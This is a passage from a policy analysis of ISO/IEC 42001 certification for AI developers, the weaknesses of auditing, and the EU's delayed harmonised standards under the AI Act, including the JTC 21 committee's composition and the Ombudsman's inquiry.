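| 6 Planning | Plan | Set risk criteria and objectives, and define how to assess and treat risks |
| 7 Support | Do | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents |
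| 8 Operation | Do | Carry out the assessments and treatments, and repeat them when something significant changes |
| 9 Performance evaluation | Check | Monitor results, run internal audits and have top management review the system |
| 10 Improvement | Act | Correct failures to meet requirements, and deal with their causes |

ISO/IEC 42001 requires every organisation to decide whether climate change is relevant to its AI management system, because this requirement is part of the wording shared by all ISO management system standards. The standard has no clause requiring organisations to assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

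The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty". A note lets each organisation adopt a view of risk that suits its context, which can be the safety definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51. But clause 6 requires an organisation to assess the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself.

ISO 31000 would let Firm A, the developer whose model is good at finding software flaws, count only its own expected loss of $12 million against its limit. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it also has to assess the $80 million that outsiders can expect to lose after its safeguards. An auditor might object if the firm's criteria ignored outsiders altogether. Firm A could respond by setting its own limit on losses to others, say $100 million, which its release would meet. Its management would then have to approve the residual risk.

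### Thirty-eight controls, none of them compulsory

Annex A lists 38 reference controls in nine groups, from policies to relations with customers. Many of them call for documents. A developer that adopts the control on testing, for example, must "define and document" how it will test its system and specify criteria for using those tests, but the control sets no pass mark. Other controls require more than documents, such as a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role, a way for outsiders to report harm, and the recording of event logs at least while the system is in use.

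Annex B gives guidance on each control. For instance, it suggests that people should be able to report concerns confidentially or anonymously, with protection from reprisals. An organisation needn't justify ignoring this guidance, so a company could conform to the standard even if its staff are afraid to use its reporting process.

An organisation doesn't have to adopt every control in Annex A. It first decides which controls it needs to treat its risks, then compares them with the annex to check that it hasn't overlooked any. It lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, along with its reasons for including or excluding controls. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* likewise says that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

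None of the 38 controls specifically mentions checking customers' identities, preventing the theft of a model or withholding a model that is too dangerous to release. Firm A would have to add such controls itself, and they would then become part of the system that auditors examine, which is an advantage of the open-ended design. An auditor could ask why Firm A had left them out, but would need to show that Firm A's own risk assessment made them necessary.

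### The impact assessment

Clause 6 also requires an AI system impact assessment, which determines how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The organisation must document the result and consider it when assessing risks. Sharing the result with interested parties is optional.

Firm A's impact assessment should include the hospital that runs vulnerable software. ISO/IEC 23894 only advises developers to consider such outsiders. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor can fail a company for having no impact assessment, or for one that omits an obvious kind of misuse, but not for concluding that the harm is tolerable.

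A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, explains how to carry out the assessment. It includes guidance on fitting the assessment into an organisation's risk management and AI management system (IEC, 2025). A company can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without following ISO/IEC 42005.

### An audit of Firm A

Firm A first proposes a scope, which might cover the development of its security model and the public service that provides access to it. It could leave out an experimental model that only its own researchers use, even if that model is more dangerous. The certifier then works out how many days the audit will take and chooses a team.

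ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system certifiers, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the AI policy, the risk criteria and the statement of applicability to see whether the firm is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether people do what the documents describe by interviewing engineers and managers, then picking some releases and asking for the impact assessment, test results and approval for each.

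Suppose Firm A made 40 releases last year and four of them had no impact assessment. If the auditors check five releases at random, they have a 57 per cent chance of missing all four. A firm can therefore have several lapses and still get a clean audit, even when the auditors are competent and the firm hides nothing.

When the auditors find a requirement that the firm hasn't met, they record a nonconformity. One missing impact assessment would probably be a minor nonconformity, and the firm would need an acceptable plan to correct it. Having no working process for impact assessments would be a major one, because it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose. The firm would have to correct it, and the certifier would have to verify the correction, before issuing a certificate. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

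A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier makes a shorter surveillance visit at least once a year and carries out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or reduce its scope, if the firm stops meeting the requirements.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for certifiers of AI management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that this is a new certification market, which needs its own criteria for auditors' competence. The contents list in ISO/IEC (2025) also includes conflicts of interest, remote audits and access to the client's documents. Nearly half of the standard's 31 pages concern how long an audit should take. Audit length matters because a certifier can most easily undercut its rivals by sending fewer people for fewer days.

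ISO/IEC 42006, the first international standard to specify what an auditor of AI management must know, was published in July 2025. By then, Amazon, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had already announced their first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, issued by accredited certifiers.

### Which developers hold certificates

The certificates vary a good deal in scope. The table relies on statements by Anthropic (2025), Google Cloud and AWS (Amazon's cloud business), and on OpenAI's *Security & privacy* and Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*.

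| Developer | Published scope | First announced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Our AI management system", without a list of products | January 2025 |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models | No date given |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | December 2024, for Google Cloud |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | March 2025 |
| Amazon | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | November 2024 |

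Anthropic's certifier was Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Anthropic lists the certificate among its credentials in a help article about its commercial products. Microsoft reports that its certificate for Copilot came from Mastermind, which is accredited by another American body, the International Accreditation Service. Mastermind also certified a separate scope covering Microsoft's Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, through which customers use models from various developers. Google Cloud doesn't name its certifier on its compliance page but refers readers to a public database of accredited certificates. IBM holds a certificate for the management system behind its openly available Granite language models.

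The public evidence is weakest for OpenAI. The company displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge and states that it "maintains" an AI management system, but names no certifier. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a product-by-product list updated in July, has columns for other standards but none for ISO 42001. The introduction to its *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certificates but not this one. OpenAI probably holds a certificate, given the badge, but a customer would have to ask who issued it and what it covers.

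Even when a certificate's scope mentions models, it covers how the company manages them. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test*, Copilot now runs on GPT-5 by default and offers Anthropic's Claude models as an option, and both changes came after the first certificate. The certified system stayed in place because the auditors had examined how Microsoft selects and reviews models, and that process need not change when the models do. This is sensible for a management system, but it means the certificate can't be evidence about any particular model.

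### What a reader can infer from the certificate

A valid certificate is evidence that an outside auditor checked a sample of the company's management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard's requirements. The company has people responsible for AI risks, a process for assessing them and records of its decisions. This matters because many companies using AI have none of these.

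CEPA, a think tank that calls the standard the first global trust mark for AI, notes that a certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude or that Gemini is free from bias. A certificate also doesn't establish that a developer's tests would reveal a dangerous capability or that the developer's limits on risk are strict. It doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity under the EU's AI Act either, because the European Commission asked for a separate quality management standard tied to the Act's legal duties.

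Certifiers often claim less for a certificate than their clients do. An ISO 9001 certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2026) reissued to Google warns about the limits of sampling and states that it is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation. Google also may not use it to label products or services. Anthropic, by contrast, described its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as independent validation of a comprehensive framework, and listed "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the key elements. The auditors could confirm that Anthropic had processes for testing, but the standard doesn't specify how rigorous the tests must be.

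A developer could make the certificate more useful by including its frontier safety framework in the management system. Clause 9 requires internal audits against the organisation's own requirements for that system as well as the standard's. If the framework committed the company to testing every new model before internal use, an auditor who found an untested model in use could record a nonconformity. Anthropic describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as existing work that the certificate builds on, but doesn't say that the auditors checked whether the company had followed it.

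### Whether certified firms perform better

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good studies of its effects, but economists have studied older certificates. Their main difficulty is separating the effect of certification from selection, meaning differences that existed before certification between those who sought it and those who didn't. Suppose certified factories have three injuries a year per 100 workers and other factories have five. If the certified factories had 3.5 before they sought certification, and nothing else changed, certification explains 0.5 of the two-injury difference and selection explains the other 1.5.

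A certificate is still useful to a buyer if safer firms are simply more likely to seek one, because the buyer wants a safe supplier and doesn't much care how it became safe. A government that makes certification compulsory can't rely on this selection, because unsafe firms then have to certify too, so it needs certification itself to make firms safer.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with matched companies that didn't, in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian firms. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching accounts for observable differences such as size and industry, but it can't rule out that ambitious managers both seek certificates and expand their firms. The study also didn't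 measure product quality, which ISO 9001 is supposed to improve.

The evidence on safety is more encouraging. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. They combined client records from several of the world's largest certifiers with confidential injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, but certification itself also reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20 per cent. This is probably the best evidence that a management system standard can make an organisation safer.

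Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found a similar benefit from ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. In their study of about 3,700 American facilities, certified facilities complied better with government regulations. The study modelled the decision to certify together with its consequences, to allow for differences between facilities that chose to certify and those that didn't. Potoski and Prakash suggest firms make the effort because the certificate gives them a good reputation.

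But certified facilities vary a lot around the average. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) surveyed American facilities with ISO 14001 certificates about how thoroughly they had put the standard into practice. Some had made it part of daily work, while others had done little more than they needed to pass. The thorough ones had better environmental performance, but both groups held the same certificate, so a customer couldn't use it to tell them apart.

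For AI, a management system is most likely to help with problems that recur, such as biased outputs or leaked data, so it would be a mistake to expect ISO/IEC 42001 to reduce catastrophic risk by 20 per cent. A firm that reviews its results every year can learn from injuries at work because they are frequent, and the employer sees each one and pays for part of it. A company can also get better at preventing common accidents while it neglects rare ones. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, a panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had wrongly taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe.

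### When the audited firm chooses its auditor

Firm A chooses and pays its certifier. If the certifier is too demanding, the firm can switch to another, and other clients may hear about it. A certifier's reputation for rigour has some value, but most of the firm's customers look only for the certificate and have never heard of the company that issued it.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 addresses part of this problem by barring certifiers from advising a client on its management system and then certifying the result. For example, EY assessed Microsoft's Copilot against ISO/IEC 42001 in advance, and a separate firm, Mastermind, handled the certification. Accreditation bodies also observe certifiers at work and can withdraw their accreditation. But certifiers pay the accreditation bodies, and neither is required to stop depending on money from the audited firms.

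Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested how much this matters in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to have an independent auditor measure their emissions every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Roughly half continued as before, and for the other half the researchers and the state regulator made the following changes.

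- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a violation as compliance. The same auditors reported more accurately under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

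This is unusually strong evidence, because the plants that came under the new rules were chosen at random. It doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, since the researchers introduced most of them together. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. An AI developer that loses a voluntary certificate has less to fear, since it mainly has to explain the loss to its customers.

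The result makes clean audits harder to interpret. AWS's first surveillance audit, in November 2025, had no findings, and Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has had two audits in a row without a nonconformity. Both companies have large compliance departments and may well have earned these outcomes. But a lenient auditor would have reported the same thing, and no outside party has repeated the audits to check.

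### PIP, where the quality system passed and the product was fake

An auditor can also miss a problem even when it isn't trying to please the client. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world. European law required an outside body to assess its quality system, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. For years, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its files.

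According to the EU's Court of Justice, the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. Over those years it never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, at least 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A French court sent the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud.

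A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it wasn't using the approved silicone. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty under the law of the time to inspect records, test devices or make unannounced visits, although they had to act if they had evidence of a problem. French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that it had.

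The EU now requires medical device certifiers to make at least one unannounced visit to each manufacturer every five years and to test samples of its devices. The same person may not normally lead a manufacturer's audits for more than three years in a row. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) found independent support for rotating auditors. In nearly 17,000 audits of factories in global supply chains, auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before.

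### How far the reforms would work for AI

Paying auditors from a central pool would be the easiest change to copy. A regulator or an industry body could charge each frontier developer a fee and pay the auditors itself, which would cost little compared with training a model. In *Outsider Oversight*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2022) drew on experience from finance and other fields to propose a national board that would accredit and oversee AI auditors.

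Random assignment would be harder to apply to frontier AI developers. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could measure smoke. If there are six frontier developers and four firms competent to audit them, each auditor will keep drawing the same clients, and its staff may hope to work for one of them next. Rotation also has a drawback, because a new auditor may need most of a year to understand how a large developer trains and releases its models.

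How well repeat checks work depends on what the auditor reports. A second auditor can easily confirm whether a release had an impact assessment and an approval, and paying auditors for accuracy on such points would be fair. But two honest experts could disagree by a factor of ten about Firm A's estimate of a 4 per cent chance of an attack, and no physical measurement could show who was right. If a central body paid auditors only for accuracy on what it could check, they would have a reason to concentrate on paperwork.

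The PIP reforms suggest comparing a developer's records with what it sells. An auditor could buy access to a model through an ordinary account, without warning, and check whether it has the safeguards described in those records. Logs showing which version of the model answered customers would serve the same purpose as PIP's invoices. When a model is on public sale, buying access is easier than visiting a factory. If only the company's staff use a model, the auditor would need access to the company's systems, which developers have good security reasons to restrict.

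Making certifiers liable for negligence would give them another reason to audit carefully. It might also encourage them to define narrower scopes and write longer disclaimers, and a certifier couldn't pay for a billion-dollar disaster. Publishing audit documents would be an easier first step. Microsoft already shares its certificate and audit report on a customer portal. If every developer published the scope, the statement of applicability and a summary of any nonconformities, researchers could at least compare what the certificates cover.

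None of these reforms would make the certificate harder to get for a firm that keeps honest records, because the firm would still set its own risk criteria.

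## The European Union's attempt to base AI law on standards

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sets its own limits on risk. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, leaves less of that decision to the company, at least for high-risk AI systems such as tools that rank job applicants or mark exams. But the Act's requirements are broad, and the EU asked standards committees to specify the details. In July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements, partly because the committees had missed their deadlines.

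### How a standard gets legal force

Until the 1980s, European governments tried to negotiate the technical details of each product law themselves, which took years. Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" (a toy must not poison a child, for instance) and left the details to standards. The AI Act follows this model. Article 10, for example, requires a high-risk system's training data to be "sufficiently representative". The Act doesn't specify whether a hiring tool meets this requirement if 3 per cent of the applicants in its training data are over 60.

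The European Commission requests standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 writes them. The Commission then assesses each finished standard and, if it is satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, under Article 40, anyone who follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

Suppose a national authority inspects the hiring tool. If the provider followed a cited standard on training data, the authority has to show that the data breaks the law anyway. If the provider used its own method, the provider has to explain why that method satisfies Article 10. Both routes are legal because the standard is voluntary, but the second is more expensive and less certain, so most companies will probably follow a cited standard where one exists.

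Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard. It can do this only if it doesn't expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and a provider that doesn't follow them has to show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

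Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission's current request covers only high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models have a Code of Practice instead.

### Who checks a high-risk system

Most providers of high-risk AI will check their own systems. The others need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved and reported to the Commission. For some systems, the provider needs one only if it has not followed harmonised standards.

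| Kind of system | Who checks it | What happens if harmonised standards are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring | The provider | The provider still checks its own system, but without a presumption of conformity |
| Biometrics, such as recognising faces or emotions | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | A notified body must check it, unless common specifications exist |
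| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law requires | The manufacturer may lose an option to check the product itself |

The last row reflects a rule that the EU rewrote in July 2026 (the law is reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards for the product. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such systems. But it doesn't need a notified body merely because the product contains AI.

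The same law lets the Commission choose the assessor in a few cases. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, and the system needs outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is generally responsible for that assessment. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body. The provider pays for the assessment but doesn't choose the assessor, which removes one of the conflicts of interest in the old pollution audits in Gujarat.

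### Three years for the first standard

The Commission made its first request on 22 May 2023, according to Anjinho (2025), a letter from the European Ombudsman. This was more than a year before the Act entered into force, so JTC 21 began writing standards for a proposal that politicians were still changing. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity, and gave the committee until April 2025.

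The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) gave notice in January 2025 of a new version of the request. The Commission adopted the new version, C(2025) 3871, later that year, with requirements that matched the final Act and a deadline of August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the Commission called for the delivery of "long-overdue standards" at a meeting late in the year.

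By then the technical boards that oversee the work had intervened. On 30 September 2025, they stopped JTC 21 from starting projects unrelated to the Commission's request until it had dealt with the public's comments on the requested standards. In mid-October, they told it to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed drafts that pass the enquiry vote to be published without the usual formal vote. ETUC reported that some of the committee's experts objected. The chair wrote an implementation plan to address their concerns.

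Skipping the formal vote saves time but disadvantages people who comment late in the process. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that when a draft takes this route, the committee will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. The enquiry is the main chance for outsiders to comment, so a disability group that finds a serious gap in the draft standard on data could see that gap enter a legally recognised standard and have to wait for the second edition to close it. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and note that the enquiry stays open to everyone.

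The boards wanted the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. EN 18286, on quality management, was the only one the Commission had cited by then. Its working group agreed the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission cited it on 14 October 2026, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

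The other main standards were still drafts. The table draws on ETUC's newsletter, a factsheet from Luxembourg's government site Portail Qualité, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026).

| Subject | Document | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Out for comment from May 2026, publication planned for 30 March 2027 |
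| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, with a Slovenian edition dated July 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | In development, after a change of scope in 2025 |
| Format of system logs | ISO/IEC 24970 | International vote due to open in November 2025 |
| Quality of datasets | European draft | Working draft expected in December 2025 |
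| Managing bias | European draft | Working draft expected in December 2025 |

EN 18286 appeared nearly 38 months after the first request, slightly less than the 40 months that ISO/IEC 42001 took. The Commission had allowed 23 months for ten subjects, some of which no committee had standardised before. So the missed deadlines are at least as much evidence of an unrealistic timetable as of a slow committee.

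### The law waits for the standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. It postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

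According to the Regulation's preamble, the compliance burden was "heavier than expected", partly because of the "delayed preparation of standards" and partly because member states were late to set up authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

The duties didn't legally depend on the standards, because a provider can always demonstrate compliance in another way. But without standards, a firm with 20 employees would have had to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" means, and an authority might later have disagreed. Postponing the duties was a reasonable response to that problem, but it also means that people whom a biased hiring tool rejects in 2027 won't have protections that the EU adopted in 2024.

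Making the law wait for the standards also creates a poor incentive. Companies send many of the experts who write the standards, and some of those companies benefit when the duties start later. Even if no company deliberately delays a draft, a company has less reason to compromise in a dispute when the duties won't start until the dispute is settled.

The new schedule has little slack. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it. If the risk management standard comes out on 30 March 2027 as planned and the Commission takes as long to cite it, providers of hiring tools will have about five months to apply it. The datasets and bias standards were further behind. The Regulation also adds to the workload by requiring the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay" so that manufacturers can satisfy the AI Act and the existing product laws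 together.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 wasn't enough

Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but that gives it no effect under the AI Act. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission said in a reply to the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose and ruled it unsuitable. It found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

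ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose its own scope, controls and limits on risk, whereas Article 17 starts from the legal duties attached to a product. It requires the provider to have a strategy for complying with the Act, test procedures before, during and after development, a way of monitoring the system once it is on sale, and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A provider could leave a high-risk hiring tool out of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but Article 17 would still cover the tool.

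EN 18286 covers these duties for any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, but overstates its effect in claiming that it "changes everything". A provider that follows the standard is presumed to conform with the Act's rules on quality management. It must still show separately that its tool is accurate enough and its data representative enough, which are the requirements that matter most to the applicant.

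### Why the other standards are harder

In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the main problems included how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. JTC 21 did not approve new scopes for the standard on accuracy and robustness, or for the one on logging, transparency and human oversight, until the second half of 2025.

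Members of JTC 21 disagreed about how specific the standards should be. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that studies corporate lobbying, that many of those involved preferred "best practice" to enforceable requirements (*Bias baked in*, 2025). He added that global companies wanted European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. This needn't be a tactic for weakening the law, since a company that sells in many countries saves money if one process satisfies all of them. But ISO's existing texts on managing AI risk leave most decisions to the organisation using them, so keeping European standards close to them makes those standards weaker.

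The standards are also hard to make precise because they cover so many uses, and no single number suits both recruitment and border control. A committee can set a separate number for each use, which would take many years, or describe a process for each provider to find its own. Hallensleben acknowledged that process standards make outcomes harder to enforce.

Some of these numbers are value judgements, which the standards writers were reluctant to make. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, had already questioned whether standards bodies had the expertise and legitimacy to make them. EU law had never before used harmonised standards to show compliance with human rights. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation, who has long taken part in European standardisation, asked how anyone could translate those rights into technical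 standards at all. Kris Shrishak, a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties who also took part for a long time, said the likely result was that a company would follow every prescribed step for finding and reducing bias, and the harm might still be there.

The Commission concedes that fundamental rights may be a "new challenge" for product safety law, but points out that its request required the standards bodies to gather expertise in them. More expertise would help the committee decide how to measure a disparity, but not how large a disparity is acceptable. The legislature left that question to the committee, whose draft on risk management leaves it to the provider, the company that sells the tool. The Commission says it isn't empowered to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements.

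CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, but far fewer people understand machine learning, EU law and the conventions of standards and also have time to write. The boards asked experts who were already active to finish the late drafts and stopped new projects from competing for their time, which suggests that such people are scarce. Luxembourg's factsheet still lists 35 standards under development. A larger membership can also slow the work down, because the drafters have to resolve everyone's comments. In November 2025, the working group on risk management was still going through requests to reconsider decisions it had already made.

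The order in which the drafts have progressed suggests that disagreement about content has delayed them more than a shortage of experts. A shortage should delay every draft, but the quality management draft reached unanimous agreement while those on datasets and bias had yet to reach the working draft stage. The quality management draft is mostly about process, and its drafters could use ISO's management standards as models, even though they couldn't adopt one. No comparable text existed for deciding how much bias a high-risk system may have.

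### Who sits in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's experts, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory searched online profiles instead and found 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9 per cent, from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees in the group. More than half the corporate representatives came from European firms.

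The Commission, however, pointed the Ombudsman to a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. A year earlier, in a written response quoted in *Bias baked in*, the Commission had acknowledged that "industry still represents the majority of participants".

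Neither count is reliable. Company employees may advertise committee work on LinkedIn more than others do, and people who care about diversity may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. The same person could also be classed as an "independent" expert in one count and a consultant in the other. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each person, so nobody outside CEN and CENELEC can verify either count.

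Headcounts may also leave out a more important advantage, which is that a company with offices in seven EU countries can join seven national standards bodies and send an expert through each. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had supported the same position and turned out to have the same line manager. This makes one company's view look like broad agreement in a process that works by consensus. Consultants don't have to say who pays them. A company can also offer its existing internal policy as a first draft, and so decide much of what the others argue about.

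EU law gives four organisations an official place in standard-setting: ETUC for unions, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for small businesses. They can't vote, but according to CEN-CENELEC (2026) they can see working documents, join any working group as experts, observe the committees and comment at both the enquiry and the formal vote.

They have had some influence on the AI standards. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU pays most of the costs, giving an average of €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to ANEC, €833,000 to ECOS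 and €366,000 to ETUC. That money has to cover all their work on standards, from toys to machinery, and a large technology company can easily spend more on AI standards alone.

The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that companies have much of the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such rules would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. This is a good reason to let companies take part, but it doesn't justify keeping their names secret, since a committee can include a Microsoft engineer and publish that fact.

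### Two court rulings on what standards are

Secrecy matters more because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. The EU's Court of Justice established this in 2016, in a case about crushed stone that James Elliott Construction had used under a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which made it swell, and the building cracked. The company sued its supplier, and the case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that it could interpret the standard as part of EU law, partly because the Commission closely supervises how such standards are developed, including through "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies.

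The second ruling concerned a request by two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org from the US and Right to Know from Ireland, for free copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission had refused, in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. On 5 March 2024, the Court ruled that the public interest in disclosure overrode those interests, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

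The ruling lets people request these standards from the Commission, but standards bodies still sell them. iTeh sells EN 18286 and the cybersecurity draft as paid downloads. The Commission says it must disclose standards that form part of EU law, and EN 18286 has been part of EU law since it was cited on 14 October. A small company, or a job applicant who wants to know what a hiring tool's maker had to do, can therefore ask the Commission for a copy instead of buying one, but only if they know they have this right.

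The Commission argues that the 2024 ruling doesn't apply to drafts, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. It adds that it has to refuse to release drafts, minutes or experts' contributions because doing so would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The argument about legal effect is sound for the draft itself. But by the time a standard is law, its drafters have made all the decisions, and the finished text doesn't show who proposed a weak requirement or who objected to it.

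### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In January 2025, the European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible" for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produced them (European Commission, 2025). In May, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of the working group that handles risk management. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, before the Commission had answered. On 28 August, the Commission replied that it didn't hold the documents.

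Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September and asked how a lack of responsibility could fit with the "detailed monitoring" in the James Elliott ruling. The Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete, because the Commission had also mentioned its power to review standards and decide whether to endorse them. It accepted that it was responsible for issuing the requests, monitoring the work and assessing the results. It said that seven officials, five of them from the AI Office's main regulatory unit, follow JTC 21 as observers, and that the standards bodies must send reports every six months. It added that the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard even after citation.

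The Commission conceded less on other points. It wasn't planning to write common specifications for the AI Act, although the missed deadlines met one of the conditions for doing so. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps issue guidance in the meantime, and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. In a statement attached to the reply, CEN and CENELEC said they had done more than usual to inform the public, and cited JTC 21's website and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

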